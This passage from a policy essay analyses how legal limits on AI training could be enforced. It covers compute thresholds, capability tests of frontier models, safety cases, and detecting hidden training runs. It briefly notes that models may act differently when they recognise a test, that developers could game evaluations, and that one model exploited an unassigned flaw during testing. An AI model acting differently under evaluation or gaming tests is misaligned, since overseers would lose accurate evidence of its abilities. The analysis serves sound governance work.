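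The Commission expects providers to make their first estimate before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate reaches 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, similarly proposed requiring notification once a developer commits resources to pre-training. It also called for clearer guidance on how certain developers must be that they will cross the threshold.

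A provider whose estimate stays below the threshold must keep tracking the model's compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission treats later updates by the same provider as part of the same model, so a model could exceed the threshold after its release. This is hard to reconcile with the act's preamble, which refers to work done "prior to deployment", and a provider whose model exceeded the threshold through an update might cite that wording to contest the duty.

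The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying such a model must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk.

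The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed limit would therefore have been harder on those who modify large models. But under the one-third limit, a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama without qualifying, though that much compute would trigger the presumption for a model trained from scratch. Several companies could also each add 30 percent in turn without any of them reaching the limit. The Commission describes the rule as indicative, so it could make an exception in such cases. It also concedes that few modifications are currently large enough to qualify.

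### Why computation during use doesn't count

A model also needs compute whenever somebody uses it, and developers have learned to get better answers by letting it use more. It may reason at length before replying, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. None of the laws above counts this compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes any duty based on it. California and New York also base their thresholds on training.

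Ansari explains this by noting that when these rules were developed, training largely determined what a model could do, and a few large laboratories did most of the training. There are practical reasons too. A developer that must notify the authorities before training can't know how heavily people will use the model later, and other companies may run it on their own chips.

Adding up all the compute used to run a model would also mostly measure its popularity. Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 8 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so the compute spent running it exceeds the compute spent training it after about 47 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. A weak chatbot with enough users would eventually reach the same total. The compute spent on a single task would be a better indicator of ability, but checking it would mean monitoring individual requests, which Ansari notes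 intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass may take only 10^24 when it can reason at length or make repeated attempts. He gives no measurement of this hundredfold reduction, and it surely varies from task to task. If it were typical of even a few dangerous abilities, omitting inference compute could let a developer reach them well below both thresholds. Oddly, the EU does count this compute when the provider keeps the output private and uses it to train a model.

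### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less strict every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They began by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability score for each model, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

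ability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, so that differences in ability came from compute alone. Their average for three generations of Llama models was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

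This number is very uncertain. It ranged from 1 (no improvement) to 50, depending on which Llama generation Ho and colleagues used for k. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was 9, with a range of 3 to 40. The highest values came from the Llama 3.1 models, which the researchers trusted less. The two older generations gave central estimates of 4 and 5 for the most capable models.

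Earlier work suggests slower improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses a 2024 estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. A threefold yearly improvement is therefore a reasonable slower case to compare with the sixfold one.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 after ln(10)/ln(g) years. That is about 25 months if g is 3, 15 months if g is 6, and 7 months if g is 50, the top of the range. If a legislature set a limit of 10^26 FLOP in October 2026 because of a particular dangerous ability, it would need to lower the limit to 10^25 by late 2028 if g is 3, or by early 2028 if g is 6, to keep covering that ability.

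These dates rest on the assumption that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that some innovations help large runs far more than small ones. For runs of about 10^16 FLOP, the efficiency gain over the decade might have been only twentyfold, less than the gain from better chips. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such a difference, and that required compute may fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. The legal thresholds apply to very large runs, so an average across all scales could overstate how long they will stay effective.

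The Commission can change the European threshold without a new act of parliament, but governments disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it higher, to ease the burden on their own companies. Better algorithms seem to be a reason to lower it. The disagreement is partly about the threshold's purpose. A threshold that marks a fixed level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one that identifies the few most advanced models in the world should rise as those models grow. The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models favours a rising threshold, even though a model remains just as dangerous after a competitor releases a better one.

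### Harmless runs caught and dangerous ones missed

Llama 3.1 405B shows how a compute threshold can cover models that no longer need to be covered. It ranked third of 67 AI models when Meta released it and has since dropped to 162nd of 240, according to *Llama 3.1-405B*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's ranking. A company that trained an equally capable model today with the same compute would still use almost four times the European threshold. It could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model was not among the most advanced.

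Compute also doesn't show what a model was trained to do. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model combines a threshold of 10^23 FLOP with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Even then, it has to make exceptions for some models, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, or one that predicts the weather. A rule based on FLOP alone would treat both like a chatbot trained with the same amount of compute.

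Critics worry more about what a threshold misses. Ansari cites Hooker, who argues that the relation between compute and risk is unstable and doesn't always run in the same direction. He also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to get a highly capable model from a run below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model is run. Distillation and better algorithms can do the same. Some risks have little to do with capability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission's research centre, proposes measuring how widely people use a model, because a biased model does more damage when millions rely on it.

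CERRE (2025), a European think tank, objects on principle to the AI Act's threshold based on one quantity. The Act began as a technologically neutral law about AI systems and the contexts in which people use them, and CERRE considers the addition of the threshold a significant departure from that.

Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable criterion for now, because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can easily estimate. Ansari criticizes compute thresholds but still thinks they are necessary as a first screen, which is how Heim and Koessler wanted to use them in 2024.

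That is a good defense of a duty to report. The threshold only has to draw attention to roughly the right models, because both kinds of mistake are fairly easy to correct. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to notify the Commission, and may have to test the model and carry out other duties until it gets an exemption. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission can still designate it once there is evidence of its abilities.

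An outright prohibition can't rely on the same correction, because the developer never produces the model whose test results could show that it was harmless. The decision based on the threshold is therefore final. A developer could offer forecasts from smaller models, but those would bring back the disputes between experts that a numerical limit was supposed to avoid. A supporter of a ban can reply that losing some research is acceptable if the danger is grave enough, and that compute is the best measure available before a model exists. That may be right, but it is an argument about how much error to tolerate, and describing compute as a first filter doesn't support it.

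A ban also gives developers a stronger reason to look for ways around the count. Few companies would redesign their training to avoid notifying the Commission, but a company that couldn't legally train a larger model would put far more effort into distillation, better algorithms and longer reasoning during use. The more it succeeded, the less the threshold would indicate about a model's ability. The state could lower the limit, but it would then have to monitor many more runs. At the speed Meta achieved, a thousand H100 chips can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

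## Testing whether a model has a forbidden capability

A capability limit applies to a model regardless of how much compute was used to train it, so a developer couldn't get around it with distillation or better algorithms. But an enforcer would have to prove what the model can do, which is much harder than adding up the operations used to train it. Someone has to define the capability, choose tasks that represent it, get the model's best performance on them, and compare the result with a threshold set in advance. A ban on "superintelligence" would require the same steps before anyone could enforce it.

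None of the laws described above forbids a model because of its abilities, but developers set capability thresholds in their own safety policies. In 2026, OpenAI declared that its GPT-6 Astra model had crossed the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. That threshold is voluntary and calls for safeguards, not a ban, but the finding shows what evidence an enforcer would have.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

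OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous abilities, sets two levels of capability. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about, and turn them into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). It must do this without human help, for zero-days of all severity levels, and in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. The definition contains no number, so people could disagree about how many systems are "many" and how well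 defended a "hardened" one must be.

OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after testing the unreleased model for a few days. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements.

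OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because the model may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it exploited a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days.

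The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating-system kernel, ordinary research tools, and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defenses. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

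*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, along with all seven in the top category, Elite. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

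OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and began releasing it two days later, with extra safeguards. I would expect the designation to be challenged if it carried a penalty. A defense lawyer could argue that OpenAI demonstrated full attacks on only one browser and one operating system, too few to count as "many", and that Irregular's results on hardened targets are evidence against the designation. OpenAI's public summary of the finding refers to "well-protected systems" and omits the words about severity. None of this makes OpenAI's judgment wrong. It interpreted an ambiguous definition cautiously, as a company can when the result is more safeguards rather than a fine.

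Outsiders could check only part of the evidence. Anyone can obtain ExploitBench, but OpenAI's published cyber results come from a version of Astra with special access, and the ordinary product would refuse much of the work. OpenAI also withheld the details of the attacks and the names of the browser and the operating system, because users may not yet have installed the patches. That is sensible, but it means a court would have to examine the best evidence in private.

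### Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological weapons

Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the opposite kind of conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2". A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 capabilities would let it functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one.

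OpenAI could cite working attacks, whereas Anthropic had to argue from its model's weaknesses. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic held the Mythos 5.1 finding "with some uncertainty", and if that finding was wrong, the one for Opus 5.5 is probably wrong too.

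*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of the public evidence, agreed that the earlier model probably fell short of CB-2 but criticized the evidence as thin. Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that, in an automated test of RNA sequence design, human participants had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic allowed the model. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its chemical and biological findings for that model.

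A model's weaknesses are also an awkward basis for a legal finding because someone may fix them. Zvi Mowshowitz raised this doubt about a related model in *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic had judged Claude Opus 5 weaker in biology partly because it spent time on unproductive checks of its own work and over-engineered its answers. Better instructions or a little more training might correct these habits without teaching the model any more biology.

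The definition of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's earlier wording described a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revised wording requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June, says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and still places it below CB-2. Mythos 5 might well have met the earlier definition. A company may revise its own policy, but if a statute used this threshold, the legislature would have to choose whether it covered models that help experts or only those that can replace them, because that choice would decide cases.

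The finding that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2 didn't lead to weaker protection, because Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards it had used for its Claude Fable models. Under an outright prohibition, that finding would have determined whether the model was allowed.

### What a score can and can't prove

Astra already existed when OpenAI first suspected that it was Critical. A law against that capability therefore could not have kept Astra from gaining it, but could still have affected later training. OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted the largest on August 28 after putting new safety and security requirements in place. An authority could order a similar pause, provided somebody tests the model between training stages.

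Success on a test is also stronger evidence than failure. When Astra broke into the browser, that run alone proved it could. But a model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have needed more time, a better tool or a differently worded request. OpenAI describes all its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. The sample may also be small. Astra failed all seven of Irregular's Elite challenges, but if those seven were a random sample of similar problems, a model that could solve 35 percent of them would still fail all seven about one time in 20.

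Scores can also depend on the software around the model, and OpenAI notes that Astra might have scored higher with different software. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on a test with the tester's standard software and 95 percent with software its developer designed for it. If the legal limit were 80 percent, whether the model was lawful would depend on which software was used. The lower score may be fairer for comparing companies, because every model would run on the same software. For a safety limit, the higher score seems more relevant, because an attacker would use whatever software worked best.

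Scoring rules can change the result just as easily. One of OpenAI's biological tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score of 80 percent as a guide to dangerous ability. Astra scored 63 percent, but it refused many of the questions, and this score counts refusals as wrong. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, and Astra's was 90 percent. Leaving out the refused questions would give about 86 percent. Only the 63 percent score is below 80 percent, and it is the least informative of the three because it partly measures the model's willingness to answer.

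Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a score may not reflect how they would act in ordinary use.

These problems would get worse if the law punished a high score. At present a developer that finds a dangerous ability has to add safeguards and delay some work. If the finding required it to destroy the model, the developer would have a reason to stop testing early, choose a test setup that helps the model less, or read the definition narrowly, and it could do all of these without falsifying anything. OpenAI's candor about Astra is weak evidence of how a company would behave if its own test results could lead to legal penalties.

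### Who should have to prove what

A test can leave real doubt, so the verdict may depend on who has the burden of proof. Doubt favors the developer if the state must show that a model is dangerous, but counts against the developer if it must show that the model is safe. The table gives the likely results if the law prohibited the abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic tested for.

| Company's finding | If the state must prove the ability | If the developer must rule it out |
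|---|---|---|
| Astra, cyber, August 7: can't rule out Critical | No breach | Breach |
| Astra, cyber, September 1: meets Critical | Probably a breach, but open to dispute | Breach |
| Astra, biology: below Critical on all four current tests | No breach | Unclear, since the test lines are provisional |
| Opus 5.5: below CB-2 | No breach | Unclear, since the finding inherits earlier uncertainty |

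The developer is usually in a better position to produce evidence. It has the model, the chips to run it, and staff who know how to get the most out of it, whereas an authority would have to ask for access. The stakes also favor caution. Let p be the probability that a model has the forbidden ability, M the cost of missing a dangerous model, and F the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

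p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the state should restrict a model once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. A state that waited until it was 95 percent sure would be acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as failing to prevent a catastrophe. Nobody can measure either harm precisely, but for a weapon that might kill thousands of people, it is hard to find plausible values that justify waiting for near certainty.

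However, no amount of testing can show that a model completely lacks an ability. A law that required such proof would in practice ban every sufficiently advanced model, which the legislature might never have voted for. Punishing developers under this rule would also be unfair, because a state that fines or imprisons people normally has to prove its case, and a developer may have had no way to know what its model would be able to do.

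It would make more sense to require different levels of proof for precautions and punishment. A developer would have to provide good evidence, though not conclusive proof, that the forbidden ability is absent or under control before continuing training or releasing the model. The state could penalize the developer for exceeding the capability limit only if it proved that the model had the ability. Ignoring an order to pause would be a separate breach, which the state could prove without establishing what the model could do.

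AI companies already add safeguards to their own models without first proving that the models exceed a capability limit. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help people acquire biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards (*System card*, 2025). OpenAI also added protections for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity as a precaution.

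### Making test results fit for a court

Developers would challenge capability tests on the same grounds that drivers use to challenge blood-alcohol tests, and today's capability tests would often hold up poorly.

The testing protocol should be fixed before anyone sees the results. It would specify which version of the model to test, with which tools and how much compute, how many attempts to allow, and how to count refusals. The number of attempts can change the result considerably. In Irregular's tests of long cyberattacks, Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent. The first figure may be a better measure of danger, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, but the law would have to specify which figure to use.

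Developers can also currently change a test while they are using it. OpenAI decided that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, another test of finding flaws, didn't reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, and replaced it with an AI agent that checked the work. It also retired a biology test after discovering that some partly trained models had inferred part of the answer from a label in the test's software. Both changes look like improvements, but a company that made such changes would find them hard to defend in court if it were the defendant.

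A protocol has to change over time because tests become less useful as models learn to pass them. OpenAI has retired both tests it used for the High cyber level for this reason. An authority would therefore need to replace tests on a schedule, keep the new ones secret from developers, and apply each one only to models trained after the test was adopted, or at least not penalise developers retroactively.

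Independent testers would help only if they independently assess the question in dispute. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. METR was unpaid and had access for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR examined how much the model might speed up AI research and stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold, so a regulator could not cite the evaluation as confirmation of the CB-2 finding.

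OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, early versions of Astra, including one trained to answer dangerous questions, and switched off the filters that normally block such requests. SecureBio found record scores on some biological tests and no improvement on others. A regulator would need that sort of access without depending on the developer's invitation, and the right to publish its conclusions without the developer's edits.

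The biggest gap is that the tests' error rates are unknown. A laboratory can measure a breath-testing machine's error rate by checking it against samples whose alcohol content is known. Nobody has a collection of models whose ability to design a novel weapon is already known, and nobody could safely build one by letting each model try. Authorities could approximate the check with harmless skills, by training some models to have a particular skill and others to lack it, then seeing how often independent testers identify them correctly. Even then, the threshold for dangerous ability would remain uncertain. For three of its four current tests of Critical biological ability, OpenAI set the threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes setting it as difficult.

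A law would also have to specify when to test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically call for tests during training, before release and after release. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a discussion of the company's original policy, reports that OpenAI planned to test at least every time effective training compute doubled (effective compute is adjusted for better algorithms). *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued for closely spaced tests because one significant ability, learning from examples in a prompt, had emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute.

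For a training run from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, testing at every doubling of compute would mean stopping at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and again at the end. Testing at every fivefold increase would mean only one stop before the end, at 5 × 10^25. The extra stops take up time on expensive chips, but they allow an authority to intervene before the run ends. The schedule would also have to cover reinforcement learning, and it should require new tests after release when better tools appear.

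### Safety cases for training runs

Engineers in other dangerous industries often have to make a safety case, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training, and proposed that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

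A safety case for training is harder to make than one for release because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to forecast its abilities from smaller runs, explain how it would contain the model if the forecast proved wrong, and state which test results would make it stop. Capability tests would then check the forecast, and a surprising score would be a reason to pause even if it was below the legal limit.

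In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to gather more evidence that its models would behave as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company was strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. The hold put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to train. But OpenAI also decided when they had met it, and the run resumed ten days later without a published argument that an outsider could have checked in full.

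Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) looks more like a formal safety case. It divides its argument about the danger of models acting against their developer's intentions into eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims, and then lists its limitations. A reviewer can therefore challenge one claim and see which conclusions depend on it. But the claims use terms such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so a court would struggle to decide whether they were true. Anthropic also concedes that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, which seriously limits how far the results of smaller training runs can justify a larger one.

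Existing law does little to enforce safety cases during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies its risk assessments to released models and only in some cases to models the company uses internally. California can penalise a developer for departing from its framework, but it may be unable to enforce a safety case for training that the framework doesn't include.

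## Finding hidden training and checking declared training

Compute counts and capability tests are only useful for training that the authority knows about, so it has to look for undeclared runs as well as check declared ones. To check a declared run, it audits a known company at a known address and confirms that the developer used the chips, hours and data it reported. A search for undeclared runs may start with no suspect or address, and if it finds nothing, the authority can't be sure that no such runs exist.

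Current rules do little to find hidden training or check declared training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. Ansari also rated 20 proposed hardware methods by how close they are to use. The table gives the ratings for those most relevant to a training limit.

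| Method | What the authority learns | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Chips rented, hours, network and power use | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Electricity use and heat at a site | Usable now as a coarse signal |
| Physical inspection | Number and type of chips, local records | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Each chip's owner, sales and transfers | Near-term |
| Chip location checks | A chip's maximum distance from known servers | Near-term |
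| Counting operations on the chip | Total FLOP performed | Needs research |
| Re-running parts of a training log | Whether the logged run produced the model | Needs research |

### Accounting for the chips

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three companies make the fast memory these chips use, and that one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. A chip registry would give every chip an identifier at the factory and record each later sale and transfer. An authority could then see how many chips a company owned and estimate how much training they allowed, but the registry would not show what the company did with them.

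Chips sold before the registry existed are the main gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect further work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. In principle, a hidden cluster could then be no larger than that, but a million chips is about 60 times as many as Meta used in its main setup for training Llama 3.1 405B. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips.

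Location checks could help with newer chips. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. However, the method can't show what the chip is computing.

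In November 2026, the US government extended its chip accounting to rented compute with a new rule. According to the ChinaTalk newsletter article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers now need a licence to sell chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. It also requires licences for advanced AI chips shipped to five countries, but exempts buyers headquartered in the US if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

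The rule is meant to restrict China's access to compute and doesn't limit anyone's training. But if the Commerce Department enforced it, it would produce the kind of records that a training limit needs. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will. The accounting is also still rough. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that China got more than a third of its compute through remote access, and in November, using a new model, it put the share at about a fifth.

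### Looking for large sites

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an analysis in which software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. They caution that this is a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

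Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would flag the wrong site. A satellite image or an electricity bill may give an inspector a reason to visit a building, but neither would prove that anyone trained a model there.

Whether a detection threshold of 10 MW is low enough depends on the training limit. At the utilisation Meta achieved, 10,000 H100s would need about a month to train with 10^25 FLOP and more than nine months for 10^26. An authority that could find every site of this size would be reasonably able to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a run that large would take more than a year and a half at a site half the size and nearly eight years at one with 1,000 H100s. It would be much less able to enforce a limit of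 10^24 FLOP.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the compute threshold at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits fall. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should still work, although monitoring becomes more expensive as more companies become able to reach the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a hidden cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner deliberately concealed the site, though a cluster at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

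The eight proposals for international agreements in the comparison mostly focus on chips the authority already knows about. Seven include on-site inspectors, but two include no method of finding hidden capacity. This gap would matter less if every new chip went straight into a monitored site, because the authority would then need to search for older hidden chips only once, when a country joined.

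Training spread over many small sites is even harder to detect, because no single site has to be large enough to attract attention. One answer is to require registration of much smaller clusters. A 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) proposes also requiring registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the combined memory of 16 H100s. Ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers would remain exempt.

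Breach of a registration duty is also easy to prove in court. An inspector who finds 40 unregistered H100s in a warehouse can establish the breach by counting them, without showing what anyone used them for. But the duty would cover far more sites than today's compute thresholds do, many of them belonging to people with no interest in frontier AI.

### Reports from cloud providers

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider's billing records include the type and number of chips, the hours of use, and often the network traffic and power. An authority can estimate a run's compute from these figures, but a wrong guess about utilisation can more than double the estimate, as with Llama 3.1 405B. The provider can also ask who owns the customer and what the customer wants the chips for.

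Software can help the provider tell training apart from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power, network use and memory traffic. Nobody had systematically tested the classifiers on customers who were trying to fool them.

Even 95 percent accuracy can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the classifier correctly labels 95 percent of each kind. It will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms will be false. An inspector can use the classifier to decide where to look first, but an alarm on its own would be poor evidence of a breach.

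A cloud provider sees only the compute it rents out. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect workloads that customers split up to avoid regulation. Ansari is less confident about cases that involve several providers, unless the providers share information. A company that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider to report it.

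### Witnesses and inspectors

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, assessed 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, many of which would also work for a limit on training. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. The people who build and run a large data centre know that it exists and usually have some idea what it is for.

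His model for whistleblowing is a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An insider can report a project's purpose and location, which a satellite image can't establish. But insiders can be mistaken or hold a grudge, they may not know how much compute a run has used, and their silence doesn't prove that no hidden training is taking place.

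Rewards of this kind also depend on large penalties. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent share would be at most $300,000. That may not be enough for a well-paid engineer to risk a career. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might persuade people working for a hostile government to come forward.

Interviews depend less on somebody volunteering information. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at a facility. Scher would consider adding polygraphs, whose results could prompt further investigation, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

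Inspection is the best way to find out what hardware is in a building. Inspectors can count the chips and collect records, but they can tell what the chips did last month only if someone kept a reliable log. The US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests similarly placing auditors inside high-risk AI organisations. That would work for a handful of large companies, but it would hardly be practical for every owner of 17 chips.

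To inspect undeclared sites, inspectors need a right to enter them uninvited. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power, so there is little evidence of how it would work in a serious dispute.

Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. He reports an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A limit on large training runs is therefore easier to verify than a ban on research that makes training more efficient. If AI systems take over more of that research, secret projects will also need fewer people, leaving fewer witnesses for an authority to rely on.

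### Measuring what the chips do

The most direct way to enforce a compute threshold would be to have each chip count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory access and power. Ansari considers them weak evidence when the owner is uncooperative, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them.

Petrie and colleagues propose a separate processor that would sit with the AI chip in a protected enclosure, monitor its instructions and data, and record how much the chip computes. The processor would erase its secret keys if anyone broke in. Its records could perhaps also show that the chip had not been used for a particular kind of work. According to Ansari, nobody has built such a processor and tested it against physical attack. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips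 would have the feature. The records would not cover chips already in use.

Another option is to use the chip itself to verify which program it is running. The H100 has a protected environment that can produce a signed statement about the software inside it. Ansari says that current versions work for a single chip but not for a workload spread over many, so they cannot check an entire frontier run.

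No chip can resist every attack by a state that owns it and has a specialised laboratory. Ansari thinks it would be enough if tampering cost ordinary companies more than complying and left traces that inspectors could find when a state did it. He compares this with nuclear safeguards, which also rely on inspectors being able to detect interference. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state, so he is more worried about a weakness inserted during manufacture.

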